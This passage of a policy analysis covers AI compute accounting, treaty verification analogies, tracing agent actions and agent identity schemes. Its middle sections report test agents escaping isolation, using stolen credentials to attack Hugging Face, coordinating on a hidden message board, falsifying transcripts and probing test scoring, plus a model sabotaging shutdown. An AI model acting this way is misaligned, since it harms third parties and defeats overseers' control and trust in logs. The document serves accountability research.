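Downloadable models may also account for more activity than their share of products suggests. Of the 20 agent projects that Pan and colleagues studied in depth, 17 used closed models and three used open ones. The three teams chose open models because closed ones would have cost too much for the amount of work they had, or because regulations kept them from sending sensitive data to another company. A count based on closed-model providers' records would include most of these projects but could miss some of the busiest and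 some that handle the most sensitive data.

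## When a total is enough and when single units must be tracked

Officials who can't count every running copy of a model can still ask each company for a total, such as the compute it used for inference last month. Whether a total is enough depends on what they want to know, because it leaves out the individual figures that were added together.

### What a sum leaves out

Suppose two countries each report 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute for the same year, and officials want to know whether anyone trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American laws.

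In Country A, twelve companies each trained one model with 10^25 FLOP, one company a month, each in its own data centre. In Country B, one company spent eleven months training a single model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP across eleven data centres. In December, ten small companies rented a twelfth data centre and each trained a model with 10^24 FLOP. Both countries used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but only Country B has a model above the threshold, and most of the obvious ways to divide the total don't show this.

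| Breakdown | Country A | Country B | What officials learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| By site | 10^25 at each of twelve sites | 10^25 at each of twelve sites | Where the computing took place |
| By month | 10^25 in every month | 10^25 in every month | When it took place |
| By company | Twelve companies with 10^25 | One company with 1.1 × 10^26, ten with 10^24 | Who used how much |
| By run | Twelve runs of 10^25 | One run of 1.1 × 10^26, ten of 10^24 | How large each run was |

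Country B's site figures depend on a developer being able to train one model across many data centres. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that this will be possible with little loss of efficiency. They conclude that rules on AI development would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

The breakdown by company can show that a company didn't cross the threshold, but it can't prove that one did. A company that used 10^25 FLOP in total can't have carried out a run of 10^26 on its own that year. A company that used 1.1 × 10^26 might have carried out one large run or eleven of 10^25. Knowing the number of runs would barely help, since eleven runs could all be the same size or one could account for nearly all the compute. If each company reported its total and the size of its largest run,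 including any part from earlier years, officials could tell whether it had crossed the threshold without a full list of runs.

If a list of runs omitted the developers' names, officials in Country B would know that somebody had trained a large model, but not whom to ask for the safety tests. Similarly, a national chip total wouldn't show that a licensed company had sold 5,000 chips to an unlicensed one in the same country, because the sale changes who owns the chips but not how many there are.

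An annual total also doesn't show the order of events. If a law requires approval before a large run, a developer that trained in March and obtained approval in June has the same total for the year as one that waited. Monthly totals would usually distinguish the two. If the developer had several runs in progress at once, officials would need the start date of the run in question.

Finally, opposite changes cancel out in a total. If one developer cuts its training by 10^25 FLOP and another increases its training by the same amount, the national total doesn't change, though totals by company would show both changes. When they cancel out within one company, as in the earlier exchange of 400 chips, officials need either serial numbers or separate figures for receipts and transfers.

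### Where totals are enough

A cap on capacity limits a total, so if an agreement limits a country to 100,000 H100 equivalents, officials can compare the declared figure with the limit without knowing which company holds which chip. Totals work best for a cap on production, because so few factories make advanced chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose production quotas as part of a system that could halt the largest training runs worldwide. They also want a global chip registry and checks on customers, and they argue that the system would fail if any part were missing. The paper advocates a pause, but its reasoning applies to any cap. A total is enough to state the limit and compare a declaration with it, but finding undeclared chips may require records of individual chips.

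Totals are enough for studying trends and for planning. An electricity company needs to know how much power the data centres in a region will draw, but it does not need the serial numbers of their chips. Heim and colleagues suggest using cloud providers' records to study the environmental impact of AI computing, which also requires only totals.

Totals also take little work to report. BIS expected its quarterly reports to take 5,000 hours a year, about the work of two or three full-time employees. Totals also reveal less to competitors. A competitor who learns that a developer has 50,000 chips learns roughly what the developer can afford. From a dated list of training runs, the competitor could work out when the next model was due, how many attempts had failed and how the developer divided its computing between research and products.

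Totals also avoid the need to decide what counts as one AI agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household that lets Claude improve its internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a service based on a GPT model. A group of small Qwen agents examines the router, and an Alexa home assistant coordinates with the rest. It is not obvious how many AI actors this involves, since the eighteen Claudes could be one agent or eighteen. The total computing used is the same either way. But that total would not help the FBI when, later in the story, it asks who connected the household to a defence contractor's network.

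### What unit records cost

The number of records is manageable for chips. If a registry covered ten million chips and each changed owner, location or status twice a year, it would receive 20 million entries annually. Agents would produce far more, since Anthropic's agents alone made over a billion decisions in August. A billion one-kilobyte records fit on one disk, but a person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 1,400 years of full-time work to read them. Officials would have to let software choose which records to examine, and could miss problems if it chose badly.

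A chip's record raises few privacy concerns because it describes equipment, but a session's record can reveal what a person asked about an illness, a divorce or a political meeting. A government that could look up any session by its user would have a powerful surveillance tool, whatever its reason for building the system. Records can also expose the secrets of businesses and states. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which a state believes that disclosing enough to prove compliance would make it less secure. They expect this to be the central political difficulty for some AI agreements, because armies and intelligence agencies will use the same technology.

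Detailed records are also more useful to thieves than totals are. A thief who obtained a company's agent records might learn who its customers were, what they were working on and which systems their agents could enter, but would gain little from its quarterly chip total. Collecting the records of many companies in one government database would increase what a thief could gain from a single break-in.

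A regulator can avoid part of these costs by leaving the unit records with the companies. Heim and colleagues want compute providers to keep selected, high-level records, partly so that investigators can connect an incident to a real person or company. They point out that some governments already make communications companies keep information about their customers' activities for a set period. A provider could report totals in normal times and open single records when investigators had a reason to ask. Because the provider could alter the records before opening them, it could send the regulator a digital fingerprint of them every month, a short code that would no longer match if somebody edited the records later. The fingerprint would not prove that the records were accurate when the provider made them.

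Unit records can create false confidence because they look precise. If 0.1% of the entries in a list of ten million serial numbers were wrong, 10,000 chips would be somewhere other than where the list put them. That is about 13 times the 758 H100s it takes to exceed the threshold in the US rule of November 2026. Copied identifiers are worse than random errors, because the person who copies them chooses what to hide. Someone who puts a registered chip's number on a smuggled one still has to keep an inspector from finding both. A software agent's identifier is easier to misuse, because copying text takes almost no effort and an agent using the copy can run anywhere. In a story told by Arbel and colleagues, an AI that gave its name as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" authorised one of the network connections. Nobody would claim it afterwards, and the very specific name did not identify anyone.

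### Nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have had to choose between totals and unit records for decades, and they use both. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, divides nuclear material by its form. Material in item form consists of units that people can identify individually, such as the fuel assemblies in a reactor. Inspectors count these items, identify them and check that they are intact. Material in bulk form is loose, like gas or powder, or comes in many small pieces that nobody identifies one by one. Plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel handle material in bulk, and there the inspectors rely on a balance:

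material unaccounted for = opening stock + increases − decreases − closing stock

This is the same stock account used for chips, but with a measured closing figure. At a facility that holds only separate items, the result should be zero, and any other result is a reason to investigate. At a plant that handles material in bulk, the IAEA expects a discrepancy, because every measurement has an error and some material stays behind in pipes and filters. Inspectors therefore test whether the discrepancy is larger than measurement errors could explain.

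The expected uncertainty in a nuclear material balance (one standard deviation) is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for separate nuclear waste stores. At a hypothetical plant that reprocessed 5,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, 1% would be 50 kilograms, and a bomb needs less than ten. Enough material for several bombs could go missing there without the balance alone revealing it. The IAEA supplements its accounting with containment and surveillance measures, such as seals.

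Chips fit the rules for items well. Each one is made in a factory, can carry a serial number, and can be in only one place at a time. An honest and complete account should balance exactly, so a regulator has no reason to accept a gap of 150 chips as measurement error. The IAEA also matches the shipments that one site or country reports with the receipts that another reports, and sends states the results twice a year. Chip regulators could do the same if both buyers and sellers reported. The comparison is weaker on scale and access, since the IAEA has inspection rights under agreements with states, while chips are commercial goods that private companies buy and resell in very large numbers.

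Periodic totals can miss instances that ran between reports. Instances resemble fuel pellets, which are separate objects that the IAEA treats as bulk material when they aren't individually identified. But uranium that enters a plant has to be somewhere, while an operator can create instances from a file and delete them without a trace. An operator that had 50,000 instances running on both 31 March and 30 June might have run a million in May. A total also won't reveal the theft of model weights, because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place, whereas a stolen fuel assembly leaves a gap in the account.

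Chip time can be accounted for like bulk material, because each chip has only 24 hours in a day. An operator with a million H100s has 720 million chip-hours in a 30-day month to divide among training, inference, maintenance and idle time. If its accounts were as accurate as a plutonium reprocessing plant's are supposed to be, 1% of those hours could be unaccounted for. That would be 7.2 million chip-hours, or about 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The largest operators could therefore hide a training run at the EU's threshold for systemic risk in one month's accounting error. For an operator with 10,000 chips, 1% would be only 10^23 FLOP.

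### New START

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which entered into force in 2011, combined limits on totals with records of individual units. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. Each country could divide these totals among land, sea and air as it liked.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), every missile and bomber under the treaty had a unique identifier, usually its factory serial number, which inspectors had the right to read. The two countries kept a shared database of locations and notified each other when they moved a missile. A spare missile found away from its listed location would have been a violation, even though the treaty did not limit the number of spares. The Arms Control Association's *New START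 at a Glance* says spares were labelled to reduce concern about hidden stocks, so the identifiers were useful even where there was no total to enforce.

For warheads, the treaty relied on declared totals and samples. At the start of an inspection, the host country listed how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. They could do this up to ten times a year. If one missile in ten had carried an undeclared warhead, ten random choices would have had about a 65% chance of including at least one such missile.

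The totals also needed a counting rule. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads without defining the term. The United States included weapons stored near its bombers, while Russia left out bomber weapons, so the two totals measured different things. New START counted each bomber as one warhead. The number was arbitrary, because neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day and inspectors would have found none, but both sides used it. Totals of training compute likewise can't be compared when developers follow different rules about what to include.

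The treaty's collapse showed how much outsiders can learn without unit records. Russia had been refusing inspections since 2022, and in February 2023 it declared its participation suspended and stopped sending data and notifications. The United States then withheld its own. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department said it had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale in 2024. It added that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit and may have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, this assessment rested on national technical means, the classified collection of data by satellites and other remote sensors. The State Department accepted that inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty, but considered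 them uniquely valuable for judging compliance.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to RFE/RL, this left the two countries without binding limits, inspections or a verification regime. Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year without verification. If the United States had accepted, it would have been able to detect a large breach but not a small one, much as in 2024.

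Chip totals checked only from outside will probably give a similar result. Sales figures and satellite images of data centres can show that a country has far more chips than it declared, but they can't rule out a few thousand extra, which is enough to break some of the rules governments have written. The case for tracking single chips is therefore strongest where a small breach matters. Missiles were easier to track in other respects, because each country had only hundreds deployed, all in government hands, and had to keep them at declared sites, whereas there are millions of chips, which change owners and fit in a suitcase.

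The START treaty of 1991 is a useful precedent for counting instances. It counted launchers rather than warheads, and assumed that each launcher held a missile with a fixed number of warheads, usually the most with which either country had tested that type. A regulator could likewise count chips and attribute, say, 20 instances to each. In the examples in the previous section, the real number ranged from 5 to 80 depending on the size of the model, so the attributed figure could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction. START had similar errors, since it counted some American bombers as 10 warheads when they could carry up to 20 cruise missiles.

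Random inspections like those under New START would be much less useful for AI instances than for warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that loading extra warheads onto the American submarine fleet would take many months, so an inspector's count stays roughly valid for a while. An AI operator can change its number of instances from one minute to the next. Arbel and colleagues add that a single conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world, so there may be no single machine to inspect.

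### Choosing the report

The next table gives the coarsest report that would answer each question if its figures were true. The last column lists evidence that would show the report had failed. When a question requires records of single units, each record covers something that lasts, such as a chip, a company or a logged action, and never a running instance.

| Oversight question | Coarsest report that answers it | What would show that it has failed |
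|---|---|---|
| Is a country within a cap on chips? | One total by chip type on a fixed date | Makers' sales exceed the declared stock, or inspectors find an undeclared site |
| Is computing power growing unusually fast? | The same total every month, under the same definition | Electricity use or chip imports jump while the total stays flat |
| Has anyone trained a model above 10^26 FLOP? | The size of each developer's largest run | A data centre's bills show a larger job |
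| How concentrated is computing power? | Totals by owner and by main user on the same date, with an estimate for everyone else | Two companies report the same chips, or the shares add up to more than 100% |
| Does a restricted customer have too much computing power? | A total for each customer across an operator's linked sites | Two customers turn out to have the same parent company |
| Has anyone diverted chips? | Serial numbers with owner and location, updated at every transfer | A chip appears where the list doesn't place it, or one number appears twice |
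| How much AI work is a developer doing internally? | Chip-hours divided by use, including unexplained hours | The unexplained share grows, or the operator's records show a different division |
| Who is responsible for what an agent did? | A record of that action, linked to an account and a legally responsible party | The identifier leads to nobody, or to someone who can show that another party copied it |

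## Tracing an AI agent's action to a responsible party

Suppose a hotel discovers that somebody cancelled 300 of its bookings at 02:14. The cancellation request used a travel agency's key, a secret code that lets the agency's software into the hotel's booking system. The agency offers its customers an AI agent, and one customer, a tour operator, had told the agent to remove duplicate bookings. The agent passed the job to a sub-agent, which ran on a different company's model and treated guests with the same surname as duplicates. The hotel wants compensation and needs to know who owes it.

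No party in this invented case has all the evidence. An investigator has to go from the hotel to the agency, then to two model providers, and then to the tour operator. The trace works only if each kept the right record.

### From the action to the person

| Step | Record needed | Who keeps it | Where the trace often breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the action to an account or key | Requests received, with time, network address and key | The site where the action happened | Somebody stole or shared the key, or sent the request through another company's machine |
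| From the key to an instance | A log that links each request to a session and its sub-agents | The deployer | All sessions use one key, or the deployer has deleted the log |
| From the instance to a model and version | Calls to the model, with the exact version | The developer or cloud company that hosts the model | The job involved several providers, or the model ran on a private machine |
| From the model to the deployer | Customer register and contracts | The model provider or data centre operator | A reseller stands in between, or the customer gave a false name |
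| From the deployer to whoever is answerable | Instructions, permissions, approvals and company ownership | The deployer, its customer and company registers | Each party blames another, or the owner is a shell company |

The investigator can use the hotel's log to trace the action as far as the agency. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a paper on the shared technical systems that agents will need, notes that access tokens and keys could help attribute an incident. Network addresses are less reliable for identifying an instance because many instances can share an address.

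The next step is harder because the key identifies only the customer. Suppose the agency uses one key for 40 sessions, each of which sends the hotel one request a minute. The agency can try to match the cancellation by time, but if the two companies' clocks may differ by up to five seconds either way, about seven requests fit. The text of the requests would show which one made the cancellation, but a company protecting its customers' privacy may have kept only the times. If every request carried a session number, the agency could identify the session from that.

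Sub-agents break the trace when nobody records which agent started them. The main agent's log may show only that it delegated the job and received a result. When the sub-agent runs on another provider's model, that provider's log may show a request from the agency but not the session that produced it. This is common, since most of the systems in Pan and colleagues' survey used more than one model.

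Investigators can still trace an action after the instance is gone if its log survives. In the household story from Arbel and colleagues, the FBI arrives three months after the agents did their work, and the Qwen agents are long gone. A provider that deleted its logs after 30 days would have nothing to show the FBI. Tracing is harder when the agents run on private machines, because the hotel's log may be the only record outside the owner's control.

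These weaknesses accumulate. If each of the five steps succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, a full trace would succeed only 59% of the time.

Even with a full trace, a court must still decide who pays. The tour operator gave a vague instruction, the agency let its agent cancel bookings without approval, and the developer of the second model may have known that the model made such mistakes. The court can use the records to establish who could have prevented the harm, and then divide responsibility under the law. Arbel and colleagues point out that all these parties, even if they mean no harm, have a reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace, because anyone who uses or makes an agent risks liability.

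### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when some of the agents escaped their isolated environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported more than 17,000 recorded events and attributed them to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company didn't know which model the agents used, or whether it was hosted or open. The accounts in its logs pointed to the wrong people because the agents had used other users' credentials, which were exposed on the internet.

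OpenAI and Hugging Face found the link by comparing records. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 19 July led its staff to files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials in its response to the attack. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

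By then nine days had passed since the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI told the public on the tenth day. Before the attack, on 27 June, its responders had linked unusual network activity to an earlier run of the same test and seen that agents were using a software store to leave one another messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders of incident response didn't understand the significance of the messages at the time, and that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

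The later steps of this trace were unusually easy because OpenAI had developed the models and launched the agents in its own research environment, so investigators had no outside deployer or customer to find. If a criminal group had run an open model on rented machines, Hugging Face's logs might have looked much the same, but no AI company would have been searching its own files for the cause.

**How METR counted the agents.** OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The test had launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 used an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

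METR could separate these groups because it had records of both what the agents wrote and what they did. It received a copy of the message board and identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files in it. It also received about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and reasoning of a single agent run. OpenAI found most of these by searching its transcripts for the board's address. METR then traced messages to the agents that had written and read them, and the transcripts showed which agents later took part in the attack.

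The board alone would not have reliably identified the agents, because they chose their own names. One called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. A later agent with the same task reasoned that it needed a different name. Investigators could rely on such names only after matching them to transcripts.

The transcripts also identify the model behind each agent. METR estimates that about 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. The search for the board's address found 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from Sol. On these rounded figures, about 62% of the research model's agents on the board joined the attack, and about 29% of Sol's did. A regulator would need this kind of comparison to judge which model was more dangerous, and Hugging Face's logs couldn't have provided it.

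To check its coverage, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Even if METR had found the action behind all 100 messages, about 3% of the board's messages could still have come from agents outside the set. Most transcripts were missing some activity, so METR thinks it saw a little over 90% of what agents did on the board. Some agents also communicated outside the board.

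The agents had also tried to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found entries in which an agent appeared to run one command but had substituted another. These were all small experiments and easy to spot. METR found no larger deception but couldn't rule one out. The board may also be unreliable, because agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it by 19 July and OpenAI didn't copy it until 20 July. METR considers it unlikely that they made any important changes to it.

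The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR reconstructed the action times and tested its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR also had to leave much of the reading to an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR caught several errors in Sol's analysis and couldn't rule out that Sol had lied in some of it. The figure of 700 is therefore a well-supported estimate, and nobody has an exact list.

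*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later account by Hugging Face, which reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs on a machine the attacker had used. The account describes a single agent that wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, instead counted hundreds of agents and concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked. The action logs were enough to establish what happened and when, but they were weak evidence of how many agents were involved or why they acted.

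The reasons for an agent's misbehaviour matter in the last step of a trace, because a developer may bear more responsibility for behaviour that its training encouraged. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether such misbehaviour stems from particular training runs. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

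### Thin and thick identity

Investigators could tie the attack to OpenAI without deciding whether it was the work of one agent or 700. Arbel and colleagues treat these as separate problems. They use "thin identity" for tying an AI's action to a human principal, the person or firm the AI acts for, and "thick identity" for distinguishing AI agents from one another as lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals.

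Thin identity serves much the same purpose as banks' customer checks. Without it, the police can't find a user who sets an agent to commit fraud. A court can't judge whether a user was careless until it knows whose agent acted. A government that licenses companies to offer medical or financial agents needs to connect each agent to a licensed company.

Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity isn't enough, because holding the principal liable often achieves little. The principal may be abroad, bankrupt or dead. Even a principal who can be found and can pay may have taken reasonable care and been unable to foresee what the agent would do. People use agents to avoid making every decision themselves, and supervising each decision would cost more than the agent saves. The paper compares this with a Walmart employee who commits murder. The law may hold Walmart responsible if a manager ordered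 the crime or ignored clear warnings, but it must also be able to punish the employee, who knew about the plan and could easily have stopped it.

They would therefore let the law penalise AI agents directly, for instance by taking away money or computing power they need for their goals. This works only if the penalty falls on the right agent. The paper illustrates this with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does. If the twins share their goals so completely that each is happy when either succeeds, Anna can accept the punishment while Betty carries on, so the law has to punish both. Whether the law should treat two agents as one therefore depends on their goals.

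The agents in the Hugging Face attack behaved somewhat like the twins who share their goals. METR found that some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments, because the results would help the group. This is a reason to count them as one agent. But the cooperation may have depended on all of them facing the same test, and the same model might behave quite differently in 700 unrelated jobs.

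Some experiments also suggest that models distinguish between losing one copy and losing all of them. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. Small changes in wording can affect a model's behaviour for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about what counts as one agent.

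Nobody has a reliable way to decide where one AI agent ends and another begins. An agent may receive new weights, instructions and memories until nothing of the original remains. A copy may start out identical and then develop different goals because it has a different task. Researchers can't read a model's goals directly from its weights, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

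### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both problems with a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Humans would own it and AIs would run it. It could hold property (including computing power), make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record.

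An A-corp would act through digital certificates. When the company is founded, the AI that manages it would receive a private key, a secret code for signing messages. A public registry would list the matching public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not forge one. The manager could then issue tokens that give other AIs limited powers. In the hotel example, the tour operator's A-corp might give a sub-agent a token to view all bookings and cancel up to five. The hotel's system would check the token against the registry and reject a request to cancel 300.

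If something still went wrong, investigators could follow the token back to the manager's key, the company and its owners. They wouldn't need to work out how many agents were involved, because the law would treat anything an AI did with the company's credentials as the company's own act. The company therefore couldn't defend itself by arguing that a sub-agent had exceeded its instructions. To protect privacy, the hotel would normally learn only which A-corp it was dealing with, but the authorities could demand the owners' names in an investigation.

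This covers thin identity. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on the incentives of the AIs that run the company. An AI needs computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp owns the computing power. If a manager gives broad powers to an AI with different goals, that AI may spend the company's resources on something else or commit a crime that the company has to pay for. Managers therefore have reason to share control only with AIs whose goals match their own. Those that choose badly will run out of money, so the surviving companies should behave like single agents with coherent goals.

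No A-corps exist yet, so this prediction can't be tested. It depends on AIs being able to judge one another's goals, or on competition removing those that can't, which might take years and cause considerable damage. Human companies face similar pressures, yet some survive for decades with managers who work against each other.

Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to adopt A-corps voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its credentials beforehand, and a buyer of illegal goods would rather not check them. They would eventually require AI agents to present credentials, and businesses to verify them, for economically significant actions. A milder version would begin with areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure. Browsers already use the technology to check website certificates billions of times a day.

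Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill for "automated companies" on 29 May 2026. AI agents would run these companies, whose assets would be available to pay for any harm the agents caused. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib welcome the liability rule but object that the bill provides no registry, keys or disclosure of owners. A victim might be entitled to compensation but unable to find out which company to sue.

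### Objections to the A-corp

The historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked the Argentine plan, arguing that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues reply that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that the choice is between anonymous agents and agents with registered names, disclosed owners and credentials that the state can revoke. This is a good argument for registration but a less convincing one for personhood, since a government could require an agent to carry a registered identifier without letting a company run by AI own property.

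Other critics object that penalties work on people because people feel fear and pain, which AIs may not. Arbel and colleagues answer that their proposal doesn't depend on feelings or consciousness. An agent that pursues a goal already changes its methods when one becomes slow or expensive, and it can respond to a fine the same way. This seems right for a capable agent that knows the law and expects to be caught. Penalties will do less to prevent harm an agent causes through a simple mistake, as in the hotel example.

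Owners might also use an A-corp to avoid paying for damage. If an A-corp with $10,000 in assets causes $2 million in damage, limited liability means that its owners would normally lose only the $10,000. The paper argues that courts can already make owners pay when they have put too little money into a company, mixed its funds with their own or used it to hide fraud. Owners who order wrongdoing are liable in any case. If these rules prove too weak, lawmakers could remove limited liability. High enough registration and capital costs would discourage owners from creating a new A-corp for every risky job.

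The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for a ban on businesses run by algorithms, because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime and to move to countries with the weakest rules. Arbel and colleagues think governments could limit this by requiring registration for access to American markets and to computing power. That would presumably require data centres in many countries to cooperate, because criminals could otherwise rent chips elsewhere.

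The agents in the Hugging Face attack in July didn't need to buy computing power. They ran on OpenAI's chips, used other people's credentials and stored files in somebody else's account. This is another difficulty for Arbel and colleagues, who expect an agent without an A-corp to struggle because it can't easily buy computing power. A stolen A-corp key would be especially harmful, because the law would attribute everything the thief signed to the company that had lost it. Arbel and colleagues list catastrophic one-off harms and criminals who switch identities among the important objections. The threat of losing assets later won't deter an agent that expects to have achieved its goal by then.

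### Identifiers for agents

Several lighter proposals would label agents without making them legal persons. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for single instances. It compares them to the serial numbers on consumer products, which help companies recall faulty goods and courts decide who is liable. User accounts only distinguish between users, whereas an instance identifier would let a client complain about a particular instance or help investigators show that a third party had hijacked it.

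*Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds links between identifiers, so that investigators can connect a sub-agent to the agent that started it. Operators could also use them to stop a harmful agent without shutting down the others. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that organisations running many agents give each one a permanent identifier, a tamper-evident record of its significant actions and a named human owner. After an incident, the organisation would follow a fixed procedure to identify the agent, reconstruct what it did and determine who had failed to control it.

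| Scheme | What it can tie an action to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account or key | A customer | Which of the customer's instances acted, or whether a thief did |
| Instance identifier | One session or agent run | Who is behind it, unless the identifier is linked to an account |
| Linked identifiers | The agent that started the job | What happened at providers that don't pass the identifier on |
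| Named human owner | A person inside an organisation | Whether that person could have prevented the harm |
| A-corp certificate | A registered company and its owners | Who used a stolen key, and what unregistered agents did |

An identifier is most reliable when the agent can't change it. An agent that logs in with somebody else's credentials is unlikely to attach its own identifier to the request. The company that runs the agent could instead have its network equipment add the identifier to all outgoing traffic, though an agent that bypasses the equipment will also avoid the identifier.

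Separate credentials help inside a company too. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same login to the software store. The login showed that a message came from one of OpenAI's agents, but not which one. OpenAI removed it from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, after agents had compromised the store. If each agent has its own login, investigators can link an entry to an agent without searching through transcripts, provided that agents don't share their logins. Agents did share credentials in July, when one found 14 that belonged to Hugging Face users and posted them on the message board.

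Identifiers also create risks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use them to find a particular agent and trick it into revealing information or transferring its user's money. Attackers could also steal the identifiers. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* concluded that it was too early to tell whether such systems would work at scale, given their cost, the difficulty of fitting them into existing software and the scope for tampering.

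The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is running a programme on agent identity in 2026. A common standard would be most useful when a job passes between companies. In the hotel example, the agency and both model providers could pass on the same identifier, so the hotel could trace the cancellation to the tour operator's instruction. The hotel could also refuse requests from software without an identifier. Someone who ran an agent privately and didn't want to label it would then have to steal an identifier or make the agent pass for a human customer.

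## Checking a declared chip stock

A chip declaration can be wrong because it lists chips that have gone elsewhere or omits chips that the company holds. Inspectors can look for missing chips by checking the list against the chips in the data centre. They can't find undeclared chips that way, because a company could show them all 10,000 chips on its list and keep another 5,000 in a building they don't know about. Finding undeclared chips requires evidence from outside the list, such as factory records, satellite images or employee testimony.

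### Inspecting a random sample

Inspectors don't have to look at every chip. If a share f of the listed chips is missing, and inspectors pick n chips from the list at random and look for them, then

chance of finding a shortfall ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^n

The chance that a randomly picked chip is still there is 1 − f, so the chance that all n picked chips are still there is (1 − f)^n. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips but has secretly sold 200 of them, or 2%. With 149 checks, inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If the operator has sold only ten chips, or 0.1%, the formula gives about 3,000 checks for the same 95% chance. About 2,600 are enough if inspectors never check the same chip twice, because the formula allows for repeat picks. At 15 minutes a chip, 149 checks would take one inspector about a week, and 2,600 would take about four months.

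*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed sampling AI chips, mainly to check what they had computed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposed using sampling to check where chips are. Countries would report their AI data centres and the chips in them, and inspectors would visit to look for a random sample of those chips.

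The number of checks needed to detect missing chips depends on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the size of the stock. A small number of missing chips is therefore hard to find in a large stock. The next table shows how many checks are needed to detect the loss of 758 H100s, enough to exceed the threshold in the US rule of November 2026.

| Declared stock | Share missing | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
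|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.6% | About 40 |
| 100,000 | 0.76% | About 400 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.076% | About 4,000 |

Chips often sit eight to a server, so inspectors can save time by opening a server and checking all eight, but this can weaken the sample. If the operator sold the 200 missing chips as 25 whole servers, checking 19 random servers would cover 152 chips but have only a 32% chance of finding a gap. Inspectors would need to check about 140 servers to have a 95% chance.

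Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply the same arithmetic to chips that an attacker has altered during manufacture. If the attacker has altered 1,000 chips and testers examine one chip in every 1,000, the testers have a 63% chance of examining at least one altered chip. An attacker who needs only one altered chip, for example to steal a powerful model, would almost always escape this test.

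The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise a missing chip. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the men allegedly replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas that carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. If a replica fools inspectors half the time, they need 299 checks instead of 149 to find a 2% shortfall, as many as they would need for a 1% shortfall if they recognised every replica.

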